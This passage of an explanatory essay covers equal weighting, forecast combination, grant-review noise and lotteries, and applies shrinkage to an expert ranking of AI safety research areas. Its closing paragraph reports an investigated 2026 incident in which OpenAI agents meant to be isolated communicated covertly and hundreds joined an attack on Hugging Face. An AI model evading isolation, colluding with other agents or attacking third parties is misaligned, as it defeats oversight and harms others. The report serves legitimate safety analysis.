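Equal weights can also help when regression is impossible because nobody has measured the outcome. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet with more stopping power, while opponents feared it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those criteria. The policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion should count, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. The bullet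 with the highest score had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury.

The weights may have mattered little in that case too. Dawes mentions that all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm. Any positive weights would have picked one of those eight, so much of the improvement could have come from ruling out the rest.

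In all these examples, the equal weights apply to pieces of evidence about the options, and the decision-maker then picks the options that score highest. A university admits the applicants with the highest totals, and Denver bought one kind of bullet. Dawes's results therefore support scoring AI safety agendas on several equally weighted criteria, but they are not a reason to fund every agenda equally.

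### The forecast combination puzzle

The mathematics of combining forecasts is closer to that of a portfolio. In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger proposed weighting two forecasts so that the combined forecast has the smallest possible error variance. If each forecast is right on average, the best weights for any number of forecasts are

w = Σ⁻¹1/(1′Σ⁻¹1)

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. This is the formula for the minimum-variance portfolio, with forecast errors in place of returns. Minimum variance often did well in the portfolio tests, so one might expect the same here.

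In practice, a plain average of the forecasts often does better. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, points out that Bates and Granger themselves noticed how well simple averages performed. Robert Clemen's 1989 review found the same pattern across many studies. In 2001 James Stock and Mark Watson tried 49 forecasting methods on a large set of US economic series and found that the average or the median of the methods worked best. Their 2004 study of output growth in seven countries again favored simple averages, as did a 2013 study of expert forecasts by Véronique Genre and colleagues. Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, notes that simple methods that ignore the correlations between errors often beat more refined ones.

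*Combining forecasts* reports that in 30 comparisons, equally weighted averages had errors about 12.5% smaller than those of the typical individual forecast. This supports combining forecasts, but it doesn't show that equal weights are the best way to combine them.

Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, compares estimated weights with a simple average, using quarterly forecasts of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. He took all 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common, estimated the best weights from the first two thirds of each group's record, and tested them on the rest. The estimated weights always beat the average on the first part, because they were fitted to it, but the average won on the second part in more than half of the groups.

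The groups overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 9,015 separate tests would. The records are also short. A group with 15 quarters in common leaves only ten for estimating the weights, whereas the portfolio tests usually used 60 or 120 months.

### How an uncertain weight adds error

*A simple explanation of the forecast combination puzzle* (2009), by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, blames errors in the estimated weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out the theory. Suppose a forecaster puts a share w on the first of two forecasts and 1 − w on the second. If w is an estimate that is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, the variance of the combined error is

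(variance with the best fixed weight) + var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two forecasts. The second term is the cost of not knowing the weight. It grows with the uncertainty about w and with how much the forecasts disagree.

For example, two forecasts of growth might have typical errors of 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors. The best weight on the first forecast is 0.68, which gives an error variance of 0.871. An equal split gives 0.910. If the errors follow the bell curve and the forecaster estimates the weight from T past forecasts, the uncertainty adds 0.871/(T − 2):

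| Past forecasts used | Typical error in the weight | Error variance, estimated weight | Error variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.980 | 0.910 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.894 | 0.910 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.880 | 0.910 |

The estimated weight does better than equal weights once the forecaster has about 25 past forecasts. In general, equal weights do better if the typical error in the estimated weight is larger than the distance between the best weight and one half, which is 0.18 here.

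Claeskens and colleagues show that if the estimated weight depends on the same data as the forecasts, the combined forecast may be wrong on average, even though each original forecast is right on average.

Smith and Wallis recommend that anyone who estimates weights ignore the correlations and weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. In the example, this rule would put 0.59 on the first forecast if the forecaster knew the variances exactly. That weight is slightly off the best one but easier to estimate. With only ten past forecasts, the rule gives an error variance of about 0.90, which is slightly lower than with equal weights and much lower than the 0.98 from estimating the correlation as well.

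They also found that in one of Stock and Watson's examples, the advantage of the simple average was too small to matter in practice. The differences in the example above are small too. Even a forecaster who knew the best weight would reduce the typical error only from 0.95 to 0.93 percentage points.

Events that surprise every forecaster make the choice of weights matter even less. Elliott shows that a shared error doesn't change the best weights but reduces the relative loss from equal weights. If a shared shock adds 4 to the error variance of both forecasts, the combined forecast's error variance becomes 4.871 with the best weights and 4.910 with equal weights, so the loss from equal weights falls from 4.5% to 0.8%. The shock also makes the past record less informative, so the number of forecasts needed for the estimated weight to beat equal weights rises from about 25 to 127, or nearly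 32 years of quarterly forecasts.

Shared shocks of this kind seem to be common. Among 1,229 pairs of forecasters in the survey of growth forecasts, Elliott found only one pair with negatively correlated errors, and few with a correlation below 0.4. Most pairs also had similar error variances. He proves that if the errors consist of a shared part and separate parts with limited correlation, the plain average becomes as good as the best combination when there are many forecasts. The separate parts cancel out, much as independent noise does in a market with a single common factor.

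### Equal row sums and a rule that adapts

Equal weights are optimal for two forecasts only if their error variances are equal. With three or more, equal weights can be best even if the forecasts differ in accuracy. According to Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, equal weights are optimal exactly when every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum. They call this the "Golden Criterion" and say that earlier work missed it, but Elliott stated it in 2011.

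The following matrix for three forecasts, A, B and C, meets the condition:

| | A | B | C | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |

C is the least accurate forecast, but its errors have little in common with those of A and B. These two effects balance exactly, so each forecast should get one third. Each row sum is three times that forecast's covariance with the plain average, so equal row sums mean that every forecast adds equally to the error of the average. Noguer i Alonso's condition for portfolios reduces to this one when all expected returns are equal.

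Real matrices never meet the condition exactly, and forecasters can only estimate them. Feng and colleagues therefore propose mixing equal weights with the estimated best weights, much as the previous section mixed 1/N with optimized portfolios. They estimate the best weights from one period, then use a second period to choose the share λ, from 0 to 1, that goes to equal weights. They choose the λ that gives the smallest squared error.

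They tried this on the US stock market's excess return, combining 13 forecasts that each used a single predictor, such as the dividend yield or inflation. The test ran from January 2007 to August 2019 and covered average returns over the next 1 to 24 months. They also tested weighting each forecast by the inverse of its past squared errors, with recent errors counting more, which is close to Smith and Wallis's advice.

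The table shows how much each method reduced mean squared error compared with always predicting the historical average return. A negative figure means the method did worse. The ranges cover different ways of dividing the data. The last column shows, for one of those divisions, the share of test months in which λ was at least 0.9.

| Months ahead | Equal weights | Inverse squared errors | Optimized weights | Adaptive mixture | λ of 0.9 or more |
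|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3% | −0.3% | −20% to −18% | 0.8% to 5.4% | 66% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% | −26% to −22% | 1.9% to 3.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 7.7% | 13.0% | −2% to 2% | −28% to 15% | 64% |
| 12 | 16.8% | 32.9% | 40% to 42% | 15% to 32% | 45% |
| 24 | 35.5% | 56.6% | 66% to 67% | 29% to 43% | 29% |

The mixture stays close to equal weights at short horizons and moves away from them at long ones. Feng and colleagues explain that monthly returns are mostly noise, which makes estimated weights unreliable. Over longer periods, they say, the predictors differ in more lasting ways. They also found that the covariance matrices came closer to satisfying the row-sum condition at short horizons.

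The division behind the last column is extreme, though. It starts by estimating 13 weights from only six months of forecasts, which would make almost any estimate of the best weights unreliable. The estimation period then grows as the test goes on, which may help explain why λ fell after early 2015. Feng and colleagues link that fall to events such as the drop in oil prices.

The evidence that the mixture forecasts better is weak. At one month it beat both equal and optimized weights, but its advantage over the historical average was not statistically significant at the 5% level under any division of the data. When Feng and colleagues extended the data to 2024, it was still ahead at one month, but the gains over the historical average generally shrank. At 24 months it reduced the error by far less than the optimized weights did, because it stayed too close to equal weights. The optimized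 weights may have done well at that horizon partly by luck, since the test period contains only about six separate spans of 24 months.

Weighting forecasts by their inverse squared errors did as well as equal weighting at one month and better at every longer horizon. This supports Smith and Wallis's advice to weight forecasts by their past accuracy and ignore the correlations between their errors.

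Another option is to drop some forecasts and weight the rest equally. Elliott and Liao (2025) conclude that this is the best way to improve on a plain average of all the forecasts when large gains are possible, but that the possible gains can be small under realistic conditions. Someone also has to judge which forecasts to leave out, just as someone has to choose which agendas go on a funder's list.

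## Research grants: noisy review scores, equal shares and lotteries

Science funding resembles AI safety funding more closely than stocks or economic forecasts do. In both, results take years to appear, a few projects produce much of the benefit, and funders rely mainly on experts' opinions of written proposals. Science funders also have decades of records on how much their reviewers disagree and how the grants turned out. Some critics of grant review want to give every researcher an equal share, and several funders already use lotteries to choose among good proposals.

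### How much reviewers disagree

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, usually has about three scientists score each proposal before a larger panel discusses it. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated this process with 43 reviewers and a common set of 25 applications, and found that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

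Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if reviewers agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. Discussion raised it to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05, so each panel had settled on a view that another panel would not have reached. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

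How many reviewers would be enough? Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, used scores from 412 scientists, each of whom reviewed three of 48 proposals. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. If a single review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has reliability

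nr/[1 + (n − 1)r]

This is another form of the shrinkage factor from the first section. For three reviewers, Forscher and colleagues estimate it at 0.2, so a funder should treat a one-point lead in the average score as a lead of 0.2 points. Raising the factor to 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found higher reliability at four Norwegian funders, which supplied 134,991 reviews. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. The formula gives these figures for the NIH sample and for the Norwegian funders with the lowest and highest reliability:

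| Reviewers per proposal | NIH sample | Foundation Dam | Norwegian Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The NIH figures probably make review look worse than it is, because both studies used only projects that the agency eventually funded. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* describes Pier's set as a mix of excellent proposals and good ones that needed revision. Forscher's reviewers saw the rejected first versions of half the proposals, but even these were probably better than the average application. If true merit varied twice as much in the full pool as in Forscher's sample, the same noise would give three reviewers a reliability of 0.5.

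Reviewers can also give similar scores without ranking proposals reliably. Of the four Norwegian funders, Foundation Dam had the least disagreement among reviewers, whose scores differed from a proposal's average by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. It also had the lowest reliability, because its proposals all received similar scores. Similar scores across proposals may also explain an apparent exception, the very high agreement among reviewers of EU grants. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* reports this agreement and suggests that the high quality of the applications was partly responsible.

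Choosing better-qualified reviewers would not obviously help. In the Norwegian data, hand-picked subject experts disagreed somewhat more than ordinary panel members did.

### Do better scores predict better results?

Reviewers could agree and still be wrong, so funders also need to know whether projects with better scores achieve more. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this in 2015 on 137,215 R01 grants, the NIH's main type of research grant, funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH converts each score to a percentile, and a lower percentile is better.

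Li and Agha compared grants reviewed by the same committee in the same year, controlling for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer papers among the 1% most cited. Reviewers had therefore noticed something in the proposals that was not evident from the applicants' records.

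Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Scores explained less than 1% of the variation in citations. In pairs of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

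Both findings can hold because one concerns single grants and the other concerns averages across many. Citations vary so much, with a standard deviation of about 600 per grant, that nobody could predict a single grant's total from its score. On average, though, each percentile point of improvement in score in Fang's sample was associated with 9.6 more citations. If a funder could afford only half of these grants, choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half would add about 46 citations per grant, or roughly 15% of the average in the full data. Li and Agha's estimate for grants in the same field and year implies a gain of about 11%. A funder with many grants to give would notice a gain of that size, despite often being wrong about individual projects.

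Fang and colleagues overstate how well the scores work when they say that funding by score would pick 58% of the more-cited half. Their 54% figure allows at most about 54%, compared with 50% for a lottery. They also make the scores look worse than they are by stressing that grants with neighbouring percentiles did not differ significantly. With about 5,000 grants at each percentile, the difference between two neighbours has a standard error of about 12 citations, larger than the average gap of 9.6, so their test could hardly have found a difference.

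The scores seem most useful at the very top. In Fang's analysis, only grants with percentiles of 0 to 2 earned clearly more citations than all those with worse scores. Li and Agha found that moving from the 10th percentile to nearly zero added 0.05 papers among the 0.1% most cited, which doubles the average number per grant. Moving from the 30th to the 20th added only 0.0004.

Evidence that reviewers can identify weak proposals is more indirect, because rejected projects have no grant results to measure. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap arises because the funding threshold lies between scores of 1 and 2, so a one-point difference counts as disagreement there but not between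 3 and 4. Still, the pattern suggests that a funder can trust reviewers more to reject poor proposals, and perhaps to pick out a few exceptional ones, than to rank those in between.

### Equal shares for every researcher

A funder could skip the ranking and apply the 1/N rule by giving each researcher an equal share. *How much would each researcher receive if competitive government research funding were distributed equally* (Vaesen and Katzav, 2017) calculates this share for three countries. It divides the government money that universities win through competition, excluding money for large facilities and specialized institutes, by the number of faculty members. The last column shows what would remain after each researcher had paid for the current average number of PhD students and postdocs.

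| Country | Share per researcher over five years | Left for travel and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $507,000 | $160,000 |
| United States | $599,000 | $418,000 |
| United Kingdom | $364,000 | $143,000 to $227,000 |

At least in the first two countries, these sums are large enough to answer the objection that equal shares would leave everyone with too little to do any research. Vaesen and Katzav are less confident about the UK, where universities may already spend part of the money on salaries.

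One equal share would not cover an expensive project. An R01 grant is worth about $1.7 million, so three American researchers would have to pool their shares to replace one. The US share is also an average over all fields, so a historian would receive as much as a cell biologist. Vaesen and Katzav therefore calculate separate shares for the Netherlands, from $290,000 in cheap fields to $715,000 in expensive ones, but someone then has to set the amount for each group of fields.

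Equal shares would also give universities an incentive to add faculty, because each new member would bring in another share. If the number of claimants doubled, each share would halve. Vaesen and Katzav suggest limiting eligibility to researchers with tenure, or on track for it, whose salaries the university pays. That would make it expensive for a university to add claimants.

Less drastic versions keep some selection. Vaesen and Katzav consider funding 60% of researchers, chosen by a largely automated check of their past work. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return on investments from taxpayers* argues for a cap on each investigator's total funding and perhaps a minimum for everyone who wins a grant. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that a low cap would rule out expensive projects and discourage the best researchers. It proposes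 offering large and small grants in the same competition and splitting the money equally between the two sizes. Researchers would have to choose a size in advance, because nearly all ask for close to the maximum when they can name their own amount.

### Lotteries among good proposals

A lottery gives every proposal the same chance of full funding, instead of the same amount of money. Suppose 50 proposals that each need $1 million pass a quality check, and the funder has $10 million. An equal split gives each project $200,000, while a lottery pays for ten in full. The lottery is better if a project can achieve nothing with $200,000, and the split is better if the first $200,000 achieves much more than the last.

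Fang and colleagues proposed that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that the agency then choose winners from that group at random or according to its priorities. Fang and Casadevall argued for such a "modified lottery" in *Research Funding*, and Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a lottery for grants in her field.

New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used the draw as a randomized trial of whether winning a grant makes researchers more productive. According to Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre, the trial followed 88 people for an average of 3.8 years, with inconclusive results. That is unsurprising with so few people. If their outcomes varied as much as citations of NIH grants do, the difference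 between winners and losers would have a standard error of about 40% of the average outcome. The trial also compared funding with no funding, so it could not show whether a lottery picks worse projects than a ranking does.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for grants of up to £10,000 since 2022. About 60% of applicants pass the quality check and enter the draw. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to measure research results (*Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025).

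So far the clearest effect is on who applies. The number of applicants rose by about 70%. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships and estimate that the lottery attracted about 500 extra applicants a year. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Most of the increase in their share of awards came from the change in who applied, since it would have risen to 16% at the old ratio of awards to applications.

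The most detailed results come from the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), whose 1000 Ideas program supports risky early-stage research with grants of up to about €175,000. Reviewers do not see the applicants' names. A jury chooses some winners outright and puts other good proposals into a pool, from which the fund draws about as many winners by lot. The program received 1,135 applications and funded 107 between 2020 and 2025 (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026, *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*).

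A fair lottery can weaken a jury's preferences, but it cannot itself favor any kind of research. The evaluators nevertheless conclude that the lottery favors exploratory research. Among proposals in the lottery, applicants whose past work scored one standard deviation higher on unusual combinations of disciplines had a 10.5-point higher chance of funding. Outside the lottery, such applicants had a 2-point lower chance. The 10.5-point advantage must come from chance or from how the analysis defines the groups, and the evaluators call these results only indicative because so few proposals reached the draw.

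Those preferences may not be as cautious as critics assume. In the evaluators' survey, 57% of outright winners strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those in the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 respondents, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Citations varied more among 1000 Ideas projects than among the FWF's ordinary grants, as one would expect from riskier work. The lottery may not be the cause, because the program also asks for risky ideas, reviews applications anonymously and gives small budgets. The FWF has decided to keep the program separate and small, with the option of a lottery. Among unsuccessful applicants, 57% considered the lottery acceptable for this program, but about half thought it raised the risk of funding poor projects.

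None of these trials shows whether a lottery produces better or worse research than ranking the same proposals. If outcomes varied as much as NIH citations do, detecting a 15% difference in the average outcome would take about 2,700 grants chosen by each method.

### Large wins, extra applicants and review costs

The median NIH grant in Li and Agha's data received 116 citations, but the average was 291 because a few grants received thousands. A funder who picks at random among good proposals will miss some of these large successes. Review scores are especially informative about them. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse produced 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1%, compared with 16% fewer in the top 5%. This favors the Austrian design, in which reviewers fund the few proposals they consider exceptional and leave the rest to a lottery.

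Ranking by average score can miss large successes too. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that novel ideas are less likely to receive consistently high ratings, so averaging puts them at a disadvantage. A proposal that one reviewer loves and another dismisses may lose to one that both find competent. A funder looking for rare successes could reserve some grants for proposals with one very enthusiastic reviewer, which would preserve information that averages and lotteries both discard.

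Lotteries may also attract enough extra applications to cancel out the effort they save. With 70% more applicants and the same number of awards, each applicant's chance falls by 41%. The total time spent on applications then falls only if each one takes at least 41% less time to write. The surveys give little reason to expect that. In a New Zealand survey cited by Vingre and colleagues, 75% of applicants said that the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their proposal. Most Austrian applicants answered similarly, although many had not known about the draw. Rejected applicants did accept the outcome more readily under the British Academy's lottery, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

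A lottery saves only the work of ranking the good proposals, because reviewers still have to read every proposal to decide which ones enter the draw. Vaesen and Katzav put funders' overhead at 4 to 7% of the money they distribute. Even saving all of that would not make up for losing the 11 to 15% gain in citations from choosing by score in the earlier example.

Applicants' time is the larger loss. Australian researchers spent about 400 years of working time in 2012 on unsuccessful proposals to a single medical funder. Equal shares would save nearly all of that time, because nobody would have to write a proposal. A lottery would save much of it only if the funder asked for much shorter proposals.

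## An expert ranking of 105 AI safety research areas

AI safety funders have expert scores but, unlike the NIH, no decades of citations to check them against. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical safety research and ranked the areas by the results. The ranking gives funders an estimate of each area's merit, which they need to optimize an allocation. The ranking's usefulness depends on how large the errors in those estimates are compared with the real differences between areas.

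### How the survey worked

The researchers, led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. They left out governance and policy. They invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of papers that they had chosen as examples of each area, and about 10% replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories they knew and said how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with two statements about each area:

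- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25.

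On average, 5.2 people rated each area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Of the 76 areas they ranked, 29 had importance ratings from only three or four people, and just five had 14 or more. These are the top five areas, the bottom three and one from the middle, with the number of raters in brackets:

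| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
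| 5 | Testing for cyberattack capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 44 | Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 74 | Why oversized networks still generalize | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Most of the highest-ranked areas are tests for dangerous capabilities, and the lowest-ranked are theories of deep learning. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and its parameters, has one of the highest importance scores but ranks 44th because its four raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

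O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional. Because the survey was anonymous, they could not check whether respondents favored their own fields. They acknowledge that the survey's wording disadvantages research that needs more than two years or $10 million. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions missing from the list.

The scores measure how strongly people agree with a statement, not how much good a dollar does. The top area's promise score is 4.6 times the bottom one's, but its value per dollar could be a hundred times higher or only slightly higher. Because the importance question sets its threshold at 100 deaths, an area that might prevent human extinction can get the same score of 5 as one that might prevent a large industrial accident.

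### Two areas and a gap of one point

Testing for deception scored 20.19 and testing for cyberattack capabilities scored 19.13. Four people rated each area on each question. The two areas have the same average tractability, and their average importance differs by a quarter of a point. They would have tied if one person who strongly agreed that deception testing was important had only agreed.

The error in a product depends on the errors in both averages. If an area has average importance I and average tractability T, with standard errors s_I and s_T, the standard error of its promise is roughly

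√(T²s_I² + I²s_T²)

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of four has a standard error of 0.5. The standard error of the promise score is then about 3.2 for deception testing and 3.1 for cyberattack testing, about three times the gap between the two scores. These errors would be larger if people who rate an area as important also tend to rate it as tractable.

The survey report gives the variance of the ratings for only 15 areas, the ones with the most and the least agreement. Averaged over the two questions, these variances run from 0.29 to 2.80, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.54 and 1.67, so a standard deviation of 1 is a reasonable guess for a typical area. For deception testing, the averages limit which ratings the four respondents could have given. Four whole-number ratings can average 4.75 only if three are 5 and one is 4. The tractability average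 of 4.25 could come from more than one set of ratings, which puts the standard error of the promise score between 1.6 and 3.7, larger than the gap even at the low end.

These low figures are probably too optimistic, because ratings near the top of a scale have little room to vary. All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5, so the measured variance is zero, but three more people might have scored it differently.

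The published variances allow a firmer calculation of the error for two areas with more raters. Sixteen people rated research on detecting hidden capabilities, which ranks 6th with a score of 18.59, and they mostly agreed. The standard error is about 0.8, and the 95% interval covers scores that would rank the area anywhere from 3rd to 16th. Twelve people rated verifiable AI architectures, which rank 45th, and they disagreed more than the raters of any other area. The standard error is 2.5, and the 95% interval covers scores that would rank the area anywhere from about 10th to about 70th.

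### How far to shrink the ratings

The shrinkage factor compares the real spread between areas with the noise, and the survey's numbers provide an estimate of both. Across the 76 ranked areas, the average importance ratings have a variance of 0.44. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, noise alone would produce a variance of about 0.19, given the number of raters per area. That leaves 0.25 for real differences, or a true standard deviation of 0.5. For an area with four raters, the noise in the average also has a variance of 0.25, so a funder should discount any observed difference in importance by half.

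Tractability ratings contain much less information. Their averages have a variance of only 0.24, of which noise would account for 0.19. The factors for an area with four raters depend on how much individual ratings really vary:

| Standard deviation of individual ratings | Importance: share to keep | Tractability: share to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 66% | 43% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 17% |
| 1.2 | 32% | 0% |

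The middle figure for importance is well above the 20% estimated for three NIH reviewers, probably in part because the research areas differ more than the NIH proposals did. The areas range from tests for weapons capabilities to abstract learning theory.

With the middle row's figures, the gap between deception testing and cyberattack testing falls from 1.06 points to about 0.5. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is then about a 58% chance that deception testing really deserves the higher score.

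Access control changes more. It scored 7.1 points below deception testing, entirely because of tractability, but is only about 1 point behind after shrinkage. This adjustment may be too large, because low tractability is common across security research. Six of the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability are in computer or hardware security. In *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a separate ranking by the security company Irregular, many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. So the experts' pessimism about security is probably partly right, even though four ratings provide little information about any one area.

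### Sorting areas into broad groups

The ranking is more useful for comparing areas that are far apart. The 25 highest-ranked areas have an average promise of 17.6, and the 25 lowest average 9.6. On the same assumptions, about 60% of the variance in promise reflects real differences between areas, so the expected true gap is 4.8 points instead of 8. A random area from the top third would then truly be better than a random one from the bottom third about 95% of the time.

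One comparison suggests that the raters could distinguish between areas. Forecasting new abilities ranks 1st, with an importance score of 5.00, while work on the theoretical limits of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, ranks 70th, with a score of 2.33. Both areas are in the same category, and respondents saw every area in the categories they chose, so the same three or four people probably rated both. A generous rater would have raised both scores, so generosity cannot explain the difference.

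However, it could explain differences between categories. Each category had its own small panel, and few people rated enough categories to put the panels on a common scale. The three lowest-ranked areas all come from one category with three raters. If those raters were unusually harsh, the whole category would rank low because of their standards.

The ranking therefore supports a coarse rule, such as giving more to the top third than to the bottom third and ignoring the order within each. Each area's funding would still depend on how finely the list divides the field. The 29 dropped areas, which include research on preventing AI from concentrating power, need separate treatment. The shrinkage formula gives an area with no ratings the average score, which would put it in the middle of the ranking, but a funder who reads only the published table might give it nothing.

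### Errors that more experts would not remove

All these calculations treat the raters' errors as random, and averaging over more raters would reduce such errors. With sixteen raters per area, a funder could keep 80% of an observed difference in importance instead of 50%. But averaging does not remove a blind spot that the raters share. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that, for a group of similarly skilled experts, the loss from individual errors shrinks as the group grows, while the loss from correlated errors stays constant.

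Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If the errors of every pair of experts have correlation ρ, then N experts are worth

N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent experts. When ρ is 0.3, four experts are worth 2.1, sixteen are worth 2.9, and no number is worth more than 3.3. A larger survey runs into the same limit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on 272 experts to assess only 24 risks, so random error should be a minor problem there. At this correlation, though, even 272 experts rating every risk would be worth only 3.3 independent ones. (A ranking of risks also leaves open which research would reduce them.)

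A forecasting tournament shows both kinds of error. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the outcomes of 38 questions are now known. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, because many of their errors cancelled. But both groups underestimated AI progress. For four benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and experts gave 24.6%. Combining the two groups could not have corrected this, since both had erred in the same direction. Because the four benchmarks are related, they are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

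O'Brien and colleagues' respondents could easily have shared a bias. Most worked in machine learning or computer science, and the recruitment method favored people who had published in the listed areas. People who choose a research field usually think it matters, and the variance among their answers does not show whether outsiders would agree.

Yet the respondents did not simply promote their own subjects. The category on theoretical foundations and provable safety was one of the best covered in the survey, with 10 to 12 people rating each area, but its areas rank only between 45th and 72nd. Ratings of verifiable architectures varied widely, so the category probably attracted critics as well as supporters.

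The wording of the tractability question may be a bigger source of shared error. It asks about "measurable" progress within two years, which suits research whose product is a measurement and may help explain why capability tests did so well. If enthusiasm for evaluation also raised every rater's importance score for detecting hidden capabilities by half a point, correcting for it would move that area from 6th place to 18th, a larger fall than its standard error would suggest. The 16 raters' close agreement would not reveal this bias, because a bias that affects everyone equally does not increase the variance.

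### Multi-agent research as a check on the ranking

One of the survey's more distinctive results is that five areas concerning groups of interacting AI agents rank 7th, 8th, 11th, 17th and 18th. These areas include security, collusion and effects that spread through networks. Some of these problems appeared in practice and in experiments about a year and a half after the survey closed, which seems to support the high rankings.

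METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the report, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

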